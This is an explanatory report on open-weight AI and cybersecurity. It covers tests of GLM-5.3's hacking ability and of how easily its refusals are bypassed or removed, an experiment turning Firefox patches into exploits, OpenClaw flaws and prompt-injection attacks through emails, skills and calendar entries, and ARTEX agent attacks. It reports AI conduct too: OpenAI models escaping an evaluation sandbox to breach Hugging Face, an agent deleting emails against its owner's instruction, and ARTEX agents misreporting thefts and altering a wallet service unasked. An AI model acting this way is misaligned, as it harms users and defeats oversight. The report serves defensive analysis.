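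Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models vary. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the previous generation, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

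Defenders with early access to the closed models can use these months to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. They need the time because maintainers fix flaws much more slowly than AI finds them.

### Anthropic's tests

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April because it was so good at hacking. They conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do.

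The tests of ability, which Kumari (2026) describes in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, ran on isolated systems:

- On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs websites' code, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be chance.
- On Anthropic's own benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos and zero for two other popular open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.
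- A researcher spent less than an hour guiding GLM-5.3, which worked for about a day. It found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer.
- The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's time, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40.

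Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but it engaged 64% of the time when the researchers presented the request differently, and a second trick raised this to 92%. A version with its refusals removed engaged every time. On two of three collections of harmful requests, this change cut refusals from over 90% to about 2% and 3%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed roughly the same. The same approaches failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though outsiders couldn't have altered Claude's weights. Other developers had published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

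Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for more regulation, so it has reasons to want this result. But CAISI had reached similar conclusions about the model's abilities, and Epoch AI's later experiment supports the finding about safeguards. The comparison with Claude is more open to doubt, because Anthropic tested its own defences when it found that they held, and Amazon had found a way around Fable's three months earlier.

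Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power. That rules out most households, but a criminal group could rent a suitable server. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at 4 bits each it needs about 160 GB of memory, a tenth of what Kimi K3 needs.

Anthropic's report shows what attackers could now do, but not how many are doing it or how much of it they could already have done by bypassing the safeguards of hosted models.

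### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's public code before it sends the updated browser to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements to avoid alerting attackers. The time between publication and delivery is called the "patch gap". *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap.

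KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes how researchers gave the model one version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. The model then worked alone, choosing the flaws and deciding how to combine them. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

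GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12. In the most recent versions, Firefox's other protections still blocked access to files after an attack through a flaw from the patch gap, so the model needed a second, unpublished flaw. It found the same one in every attempt. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

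The researchers rented GLM-5.3 from several providers, including Z.ai, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. They presented the work as a security exercise, but write that a real attacker's requests would otherwise have looked the same. The problem is therefore not limited to downloaded copies.

The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, so a beginner couldn't have repeated it for $1,000. The same method failed against Chrome after roughly another $100,000 of spending. The researchers don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

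The researchers also explicitly make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. They recommend that projects keep fixes private until they can ship them, shorten the wait between publication and release, and avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome already update every week. KIberblick adds that the researchers worry most about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

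Closing the source code wouldn't remove the problem. Ament and colleagues point out that Anthropic has shown Mythos doing something similar with Windows, which is closed-source, though they haven't tested whether an open-weight model can do the same.

### Lambert's prediction

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued against alarm over open weights since Anthropic announced Mythos. But Lambert conceded in an April post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that the danger from an open model as good as Mythos was harder to dismiss than the earlier, more hypothetical worries about GPT-4.

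By October Lambert was more confident. In an article that *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) dates to 6 October, Lambert noted that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, Lambert wrote, "it seems like the world would have been more or less fine". Lambert thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. Lambert added that the people warning about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction and were likely to be wrong.

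A series of serious vulnerabilities, which some people called "Black October", was then disclosed in widely used software, including the code-hosting program GitLab. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the prediction but admitted being nervous about it and not being a cybersecurity expert. Lambert conceded that "fine" had been too vague a word, now expected the software industry to have to change how it works at great expense, and gave more credit to people who had spoken soberly of a new period of instability.

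Lambert also revisited the other side's claims. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Anthropic's claim is much easier to defend than Wiblin's, and Lambert's evidence mostly concerns Wiblin's.

The lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence than it looks, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Attackers who have found a good exploit also have a reason to use it quietly. And before GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent months with Mythos and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in that time. Even if little happened in September, more might have happened if GLM-5.3 had arrived in April.

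Lambert's other argument, that an exploit is only one stage of an attack, is better. The Firefox exploit would harm nobody until an attacker got people to visit the malicious page. This is an obstacle, though criminals have long experience of luring people to websites. "Black October" is ambiguous evidence, because a disclosed vulnerability may mean that a defender found it first. Lambert takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working.

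The two sides disagree more about what would count as serious harm than about the facts. Anthropic and Epoch AI have good evidence that GLM-5.3 makes skilled attacks cheaper, but neither has shown how much damage has resulted. Lambert has no good evidence that the damage will stay small, but he is probably right that predictions of immediate disaster were exaggerated.

### Hugging Face under attack

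Defenders can remove restrictions too, and in July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software, needed an unrestricted model after finding that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. The attack began with a malicious dataset that used two weaknesses in the company's data processing to run code on one of its machines. The intruder stole credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as a swarm of AI agents that carried out many thousands of actions.

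AI software that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts detected the intrusion. The company first gave the more than 17,000 recorded events to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't tell someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, in hours rather than days. Running it locally also meant that this analysis didn't send the stolen passwords or attack data outside the company.

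The intruders were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the break-in had happened during an evaluation of its models, and Cybernews reports that the agents had escaped their test environment. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier without knowing who was responsible, which model was involved, or whether that model was open or closed. The defenders had used the open-weight model, and OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed.

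This is good evidence that filters on hosted models can lock out people with a legitimate and urgent need. It is weaker evidence for releasing a model like GLM-5.3. Hugging Face needed a model that could read a log without refusing. It used the older GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention needing a model that could write exploits. Providers could also approve security teams in advance and give them versions with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did for the researchers who broke into OpenAI's forum, but that works only for teams that apply before they need it.

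Hugging Face says that its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further, and according to The Next Web believes that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, and it does seem to go well beyond this case, in which the model was mainly used to work out what had already happened. The company's practical advice, that security teams should choose and test a capable model that runs on their own machines before anyone attacks them, is easier to accept.

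## Risks to the people who run an open agent themselves

Hugging Face has staff who watch its servers. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home has to do that work alone.

An agent becomes dangerous to its owner when it can access private data, read untrusted text, and communicate with the outside (Rav, 2026, *The Clawdbot Trifecta*). If any of the three is missing, an attacker cannot complete the attack. An agent without private data has nothing to leak, and one that never reads a stranger's text gives strangers no way to instruct it. An email assistant has all three, because the inbox contains private data and strangers' text, and the assistant can send messages.

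Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, describe an attack like Chen and colleagues' invented example, with the instructions hidden in a report attached to an email. Some of the models they tested would obey the instructions and upload the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. Rekt News reports that a researcher got a private key out of someone's OpenClaw in five minutes with an email.

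Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, trace how a planted instruction can lead an agent to act, then enter its memory and influence later sessions.

A company that hosts an agent could notice the same strange command in a thousand accounts. When someone runs an agent at home, they are the only person who might notice, and they may be asleep while it works.

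### What went wrong with OpenClaw

In early 2026, a single malicious link could give an attacker control of an entire OpenClaw gateway, through a flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity (CVE-2026-25253), according to the security vendor Arms Cyber. Owners manage OpenClaw through a control page in their browser. That page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected without asking, and sent the owner's access token, which works like a password. An attacker could put their own server's address in the link and collect the token. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) adds that these control pages also store keys for several AI services. OpenClaw fixed the flaw, an ordinary programming mistake, in late January.

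**The web page that seized a local agent.** In February the company Oasis Security found that an owner didn't even have to click on anything in a malicious page. As The Hacker News (2026) describes it, the attack went like this:

1. A script on the page opened a connection to the gateway on the visitor's own computer. Browsers don't block this type of connection.
2. The script guessed the gateway's password again and again. OpenClaw didn't limit guesses that came from the same machine.
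3. Once it had the password, the script registered as a trusted device. The owner normally has to confirm a new device, but the gateway approved local ones automatically.

OpenClaw's programmers had treated every connection from the owner's machine as if it came from the owner. Running the agent locally gave no protection, because the owner's browser runs on the same machine and loads pages from strangers. OpenClaw released a fix in less than 24 hours.

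**Exposed installations.** By default, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), and the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for reaching it from elsewhere. Many owners put it on the open internet anyway. Censys, which scans the internet, counted these exposed installations, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports SecurityScorecard's figures. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives a count by the security firm Bitsight, and a post on longform.social compares two later counts.

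| Counted by | Date in 2026 | Installations | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages titled with one of two earlier project names |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Everything seen over 13 days |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses | Its own scan |
| SecurityScorecard | February, later figure | 135,000 | Its own scan |
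| Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | Pages recognised by technical traits, whatever their title |

The January count by Censys missed any installation whose page already had the new name. A count over 13 days includes machines that were online for only one day, and one address can host several installations. The fall between February and March may be real or may come from the use of different scanners. All of these figures are below the hundreds of thousands that Xakep reports.

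eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026) notes that most of the exposed installations in the January count still required a token. But a token helps little if a software flaw lets attackers bypass it. SecurityScorecard judged that attackers could run commands on 12,812 installations, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

**Malicious skills.** By 2 February, VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills and found malicious traits in hundreds. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) attributes 314 malicious skills to a single publisher on ClawHub. One of them, "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it. Its instructions told users to download and run another program first. On a Mac, following them installed Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords,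 browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

Later that month the security company Straiker found 71 malicious skills among 3,505, or about 2%, according to The Hacker News, whereas one publisher alone accounts for about 10% of VirusTotal's sample. ClawHub may have removed that publisher's skills in the meantime, and the companies may also have defined "malicious" differently. VirusTotal's "hundreds" includes skills that are merely careless, such as those with a password left in the code. ClawSecure's much higher figure of 41.7% counts vulnerabilities, most of which are presumably accidental.

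ClawHub now has VirusTotal scan new skills, but the maintainers call this "not a silver bullet", as aifrankly points out in *Local Does Not Equal Safe*. Trend Micro found a skill that VirusTotal had labelled benign. The skill sent the agent to a website for installation instructions, and the malicious command was on that website.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted on X in February that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails against her instructions. She had told it to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It kept deleting after she wrote from her phone telling it to stop, so she ran to her computer and stopped it there. By her account, the inbox was so large that OpenClaw condensed the conversation and lost her instruction to wait.

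There was no attacker. The rule existed only as text in the prompt, where the harness could lose it and the model could fail to follow it. If the harness itself had required approval for each deletion, losing the rule wouldn't have mattered.

### OpenClaw and five commercial versions

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry out harmful requests. The researchers wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the course of a break-in, from exploring the target to stealing data and destroying files. They ran the tests on OpenClaw and on five products that Chinese companies have built on it.

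| Agent | Maker | Where it runs | Attacks that worked | Without the exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Cloud | 16% | 7% |
| OpenClaw | Open-source project | Owner's machine | 20% | 9% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | Cloud | 30% | 20% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Cloud, or connected to a local OpenClaw | 41% | 31% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | Owner's machine | 50% | 41% |
| QClaw | Tencent | Owner's machine | 55% | 46% |

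The last column, calculated from the researchers' results, leaves out the two categories for exploring a target, which account for 26 of the 40 attacks that worked on OpenClaw. In those categories, an attack counts as successful if the agent does something like list the computer's network addresses, which owners often want for innocent reasons.

The agents used different models, so the table can't separate the harness's effect from the model's. Two comparisons come closer to doing so. When the researchers kept OpenClaw and replaced GPT-5.4 mini with Kimi K2.5, successful attacks rose from 40 to 50. GPT-5.4 mini had refused all 14 attempts to obtain passwords and keys, while Kimi K2.5 complied with four, including a search of the owner's command history for the word "password". When they kept Kimi K2.5 and replaced OpenClaw with KimiClaw, successful attacks rose from 50 to 84. Attempts to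 spread to other machines on the network worked 8 times out of 12 in KimiClaw and once in OpenClaw.

In this study, the harness affected safety more than the model did, and four of the five commercial versions were less safe than the free program they were built on. However, most of the tests seem to give the harmful request directly to the agent. They measure what an attacker could do after reaching the agent, for example with a stolen token, more than how easily a stranger's email could take control of it.

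### What operating systems already know how to prevent

An operating system assumes that users make mistakes and that programs may be malicious. It doesn't rely on their good behaviour, and its kernel refuses access to things they have no right to. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, propose treating agents in the same way, with the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel. They then tested which of an operating system's protections four open-source agents have and whether they work:

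- OpenClaw itself.
- IronClaw, a rewrite with security as its main aim.
- Nanobot, which keeps its core to fewer than 6,000 lines of code.
- NemoClaw, the NVIDIA package that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a program can reach only selected files and connections.

The researchers ran each agent on a virtual machine, which they reset before every test. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded what happened on the machine, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own report. They tried each of 16 attacks up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once. All the agents used the same model, a Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, and the recommended settings.

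| Protection | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which tools and programs run | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Keeping users, skills and memory apart | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on outside contacts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs that nobody can alter | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Successful attacks in total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

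Four of the attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot, because these agents lack the features involved.

Sandboxes made the clearest difference, mostly stopping attackers from rewriting the agent's code or reading passwords from the owner's home folder. OpenClaw and Nanobot both have sandboxes that are off by default. Nanobot's is off because it works only on Linux, and the researchers switched it on, as the project recommends.

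All four agents revealed one user's secret to another. Operating systems solved this problem decades ago by giving each program its own memory, but a harness puts everything into one prompt. All four also sent unwanted messages to a third person when an attacker asked. Pirch and colleagues think a harness could give each tool call only the information it needs, but they found no agent that does this.

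Prompt injection is harder to defend against. A processor can mark part of its memory as data and refuse to execute it, but a language model can't reliably tell data from instructions. Training doesn't always help. In a study that Help Net Security summarises, agents retrained on a larger collection of injection attacks became easier to hijack in three of four tests. Known protections can therefore limit what a hijacked agent does, but can't prevent the hijacking.

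The choice of model seems to matter a lot for OpenClaw, although Pirch and colleagues conclude that it makes little difference to many of the attacks. In their tests on OpenClaw, 5 of the 16 attacks worked with GPT-5.5 and 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an OpenClaw owner relies heavily on the model's judgement. Attackers could probably do better, since the researchers didn't adapt most of their prompts to the stronger models. With IronClaw, 6 of the 7 successful attacks still worked with GPT-5.5.

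The results look less alarming for someone who is the only person allowed to message their agent. Eleven of the 16 attacks begin with a message from an approved contact, so a stranger could carry them out only through a prompt injection or a flaw such as OpenClaw's weak checks on senders.

Another common protection is to ask the owner before risky actions. Shan and colleagues tested 47 attacks on OpenClaw with six models. OpenClaw blocked between 17% and 83% of them, depending on the model. After the researchers added a layer that recognises risky commands and asks for approval, the range was 19% to 92%, so with the worst-performing model most attacks still succeeded. Owners who get such requests all day may also start approving them without reading them.

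### Openness, autonomy, defaults and immaturity

| What went wrong | Main cause | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| One-click takeover | Immaturity | Keys stored behind the control page |
| Web page seizing a local agent | Immaturity | A default that trusted local connections |
| Exposed installations | Owners' own settings | No provider to warn them |
| Malicious skills | A registry open to anyone | Agents that follow instructions they find online |
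| Deleted email | Autonomy | A safety rule that existed only in the prompt |
| All 16 attacks on OpenClaw | Poor defaults | A model that seldom refused |

Openness contributed to these problems because anyone could publish a skill, and anyone could install the program on a public server without a provider noticing, though public source code isn't the main cause of any of them. Both kinds of open access are drawbacks of an open project, but a registry's operators can check its skills without making the harness closed source.

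The project's immaturity should matter less with time. Most of the incidents happened when it was about three months old and its programmers had done little testing. Autonomy is a more lasting problem. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), thinks agents become more interesting and more dangerous as their owners give them more access. By contrast, SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* plays down autonomy and names exposed infrastructure as the immediate risk. That was probably true of the installations SecurityScorecard scanned in February, but exposed infrastructure doesn't explain what happened to Yue's inbox.

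Unsafe defaults are the easiest cause to remove, but the project's record on them is mixed. TechSpot reports that OpenClaw 2.0 still came with the sandbox off, months after VirusTotal had advised owners to use one. The reason may be that a sandbox makes an agent less useful, for example by blocking access to a folder the owner wants tidied. But most people keep the default settings, including those who don't know what a sandbox is. The new version did add other protections. It keeps passwords out of the conversation and the model's prompt, shows where a plugin comes from before installing it, and cancels an approval if an automated task starts behaving differently.

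### Closed agents and agents that companies run

Claude Desktop, Anthropic's closed-source agent for personal computers, had a weakness similar to the one Oasis Security found in OpenClaw. Its Dispatch feature lets people send it tasks from their phone. The researcher Gal Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted commands from an ordinary signed-in session on the Claude website, and so from any browser extension that can run scripts there. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a test in which an extension sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. When Claude hesitated, a follow-up message written as if by the user reassured it. The extension clicked every "Allow" button itself, and the package then ran a program on the computer.

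Weizman's company, Forever Security, reported this to Anthropic on 14 May. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later but closed it as a duplicate of something it had already found. In October it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November the attack still worked. Anthropic had closed Dispatch to new users, but existing users could still use it. The researchers know of no real attacks.

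OpenClaw fixed its flaw within a day, while Anthropic left the one in Dispatch open for almost six months. This comparison makes OpenClaw look slightly better than it should, because its flaw was more urgent and probably easier to fix. Any web page could exploit it, whereas the attack on Dispatch needs a malicious or compromised extension. Still, Anthropic's customers couldn't have read about the problem in a public advisory, as OpenClaw's users can.

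Two other cases point the same way:

- In July, researchers at Manifold Security reported that any extension able to run scripts on the Claude website could still start tasks in Claude for Chrome, such as reading the user's Gmail. Anthropic had restricted such requests to nine fixed tasks in May, but the gap remained eight versions later, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026). The user still had to approve the task unless they had turned approvals off.
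- The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* describes a test by the security company LayerX. A user asked Claude to check the calendar and "take care of it". One entry contained instructions to download and run some code, and Claude did so through an extension for Claude Desktop. LayerX says that Anthropic declined to change this, because it wants Claude to be able to combine its tools freely.

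The calendar attack is a problem of autonomy in a closed product, and publishing or hiding the code would make no difference to it.

Large companies can also lose control of what they distribute. On 17 November an attacker published two versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, an open-source toolkit for building agents, with added code that stole passwords and cloud credentials. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) explains that the code ran every time the programming language Python started, even if nobody used the framework. The operators of Python's public package index withdrew the first version after 31 minutes. The attacker uploaded the second two minutes later, and it stayed up for about eight minutes. The quick response kept the damage small, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on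 PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates about 150 downloads in all.

These cases don't establish whether open or closed agents are safer overall, since Anthropic may have fixed other flaws without announcing them.

### Who bears the loss

If a self-run agent leaks its owner's passwords, the owner usually can't claim compensation from anyone. The MIT licence provides the software "as is" and rules out claims against its authors. Commercial providers limit their liability too, but they can warn customers, and they lose business if they handle a leak badly. Some losses are also permanent. Several of the malicious skills targeted cryptocurrency wallets, and cryptocurrency transfers can't be recalled, unlike fraudulent card payments, which banks can often reverse.

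In response, Microsoft's security researchers advised in February against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. They recommended a separate machine with its own limited accounts and no sensitive data, The Hacker News reports. This would contain most of the attacks described above, but it would also prevent people from using OpenClaw as an email assistant, which is why many install it.

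An agent with access to its owner's inbox can also harm other people by leaking what friends and customers wrote. At work, the largest loss may fall on an employer who doesn't know the agent exists. Insight's *AI is Moving to the Edge and Security Teams Need to Prepare* explains that when a company buys a cloud assistant, its administrators can restrict what the assistant reaches and look at the provider's logs, but by default they can do neither with an agent that an employee installs on a laptop. That agent acts with the employee's access rights, so its actions can look like the employee's. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that security teams check code and access policies but seldom an agent's skills, instructions or memory.

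Insight sells IT services, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. But companies do seem to struggle even with agents they know about. Help Net Security cites a survey by Palo Alto Networks, itself a security vendor, in which 40% of organisations had difficulty retracing what their AI agents had done.

Employers can't remove this blind spot by banning OpenClaw. Forever Security found personal Claude accounts on its customers' work computers, with Dispatch set up to take commands from other devices. Weizman argues that a malicious extension in an employee's home browser could then run commands on the work laptop. The researchers didn't test the attack between two computers. If it works, the employer could lose source code through a closed product it never bought, on an account it can't see.

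## Misuse of published agent tools: the ARTEX case

Since the summer of 2026, many attackers who use AI agents to break into computers have chosen ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing. In a penetration test, security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before criminals do. ARTEX gives much of this work to AI agents. The operator enters a target and a goal, the software divides the goal into tasks, and several agents carry them out with existing security tools and report what they find.

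iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes ARTEX as a harness that gives a model a planner, a shared record of discoveries and a way to run commands. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the operator chooses which one to connect, as an OpenClaw owner does.

### From release to FBI warning

GitHub user Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). From August, some had agents search GitHub for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in public code. The agents then used the ones that still worked to get into Microsoft cloud accounts. One agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes.

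On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that an attacker had used ARTEX to break into a South Korean finance company. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* names three banks, Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, and reports that the attacks exposed personal data of about 67,000 people. The attacker had combined ARTEX with Claude Code. On 8 October Autumn-27 condemned the misuse, denied any part in it and withdrew the code, which already had more than 12,000 forks.

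Larger campaigns followed the withdrawal. Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, had obtained credentials belonging to ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. ConnectWise's backup program had access to its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, so the agents could try one customer after another. On 17 October Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike regards as a Chinese espionage group, began using ARTEX against foreign ministries, telecom providers and defence companies. The FBI published a warning on 13 November. Later that month Microsoft named six groups that had adopted the tool, two of them North Korean.

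Reports of these attacks often confuse targets with victims. *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (Infosecurity Magazine) says the ConnectWise attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customers, but *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (IBTimes UK) notes that this figure counts attempts. The better figures in the table come from the security firm Huntress, reported in *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* (Tom's Hardware), and from CrowdStrike, reported in *CrowdStrike* (The Vanguard USA).

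| Attacker | Targets | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker of South Korean banks | Three banks named | Personal data of about 67,000 people |
| Storm-0940, through ConnectWise | More than 2,250 customers | Successful sign-ins at more than 300 by 17 October |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations | Nine confirmed break-ins, about 140 including likely ones |
| South Korean gang, using mostly ARTEX | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records; police arrested seven people |

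The European Commission switched off two internal systems in late November after an ARTEX attack, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. Unidentified attackers also stole data from three American intelligence agencies, apparently using ARTEX.

The argument against publishing tools like ARTEX has four premises:

1. The tool lets attackers do things they couldn't do before, or do them much faster.
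2. They had no equally good substitute.
3. Nobody can take the release back.
4. The harm is greater than the benefit to defenders.

### Familiar methods at much greater speed

Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Its agents run tools that testers and criminals already had. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike agrees. He told reporters that the main threat is the speed and scale of existing methods, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. He estimates that a hacker at a keyboard sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can send more than 1,500.

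Vapor Panda was already a skilled group when it adopted ARTEX. It then attacked organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days from a single control server, and added pharmaceutical, semiconductor and nuclear companies to its usual targets. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a human operator who still gave instructions in Chinese at decision points. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents login keys from a 2022 file, and the victim had probably never changed those keys.

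The speed also makes the agents easy to notice. Storm-0940's agents tried more than 151,000 times to guess the passwords of 327 accounts and failed every time. The group got in with ConnectWise's stolen credentials instead. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but expects later ones to be harder to detect.

The FBI also believes that ARTEX lets people with very little technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once. The evidence for this is thinner, and the most detailed comes from the security company Check Point, which found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases open to anyone on the internet. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) summarises what the databases contained.

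One operator set 292 objectives, all aimed at stealing cryptocurrency, and then gave no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, including serious vulnerabilities, but the operator earned nothing. Some agents reported successful thefts because a website's software had returned "success", although the operator's wallet still held $0.

Another operator wanted Apple signing certificates, which let people install iPhone apps from outside the App Store. For about two weeks, the agents targeted ten businesses that deal in these certificates, while the operator mostly asked about progress. The agents stole more than 300 certificates, three of which passed every check. Check Point estimates the model fees at $700 to $1,500 for about 36 billion tokens. At that rate, the 1.4 billion tokens that ARTEX's planning agents used in one of Vapor Panda's break-ins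 would cost around $30 to $60.

The cryptocurrency campaign failed to make money but still did damage. One agent found credentials that let it change the apps a wallet service distributed to its customers. Nobody had told it to attack those customers, but it changed a file and checked that the method worked. Somebody later restored the original file.

Ten badly secured installations are also a poor sample, because operators who leave their own databases open are probably less competent than average, and the better ones would not have been in Check Point's data. ARTEX clearly makes skilled groups faster. It also seems to get unskilled people into systems they couldn't have entered alone, though it is less clear that they know what to do once inside.

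### What attackers could have used instead

The marginal risk of a release is the harm people do with it minus the harm they would have done without it. If a gang steals 100,000 records with ARTEX and would have stolen 80,000 with some other tool, the release accounts for 20,000. The harm they would have done without it is always a guess, and it depends on the attacker. Salt Typhoon, one of the Chinese groups on Microsoft's list, had broken into at least eight American telecom companies by 2024, so ARTEX probably just saves it time. If a beginner would otherwise have given up, the release accounts for all the harm the beginner does with it.

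Criminals have long used tools made for security testers. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, has been free to download since 2003, and attackers have used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, for years. Both need an operator who knows what to do next, whereas in ARTEX the model decides. A skilled group such as Salt Typhoon could therefore use these older tools instead of ARTEX, but a beginner would struggle to.

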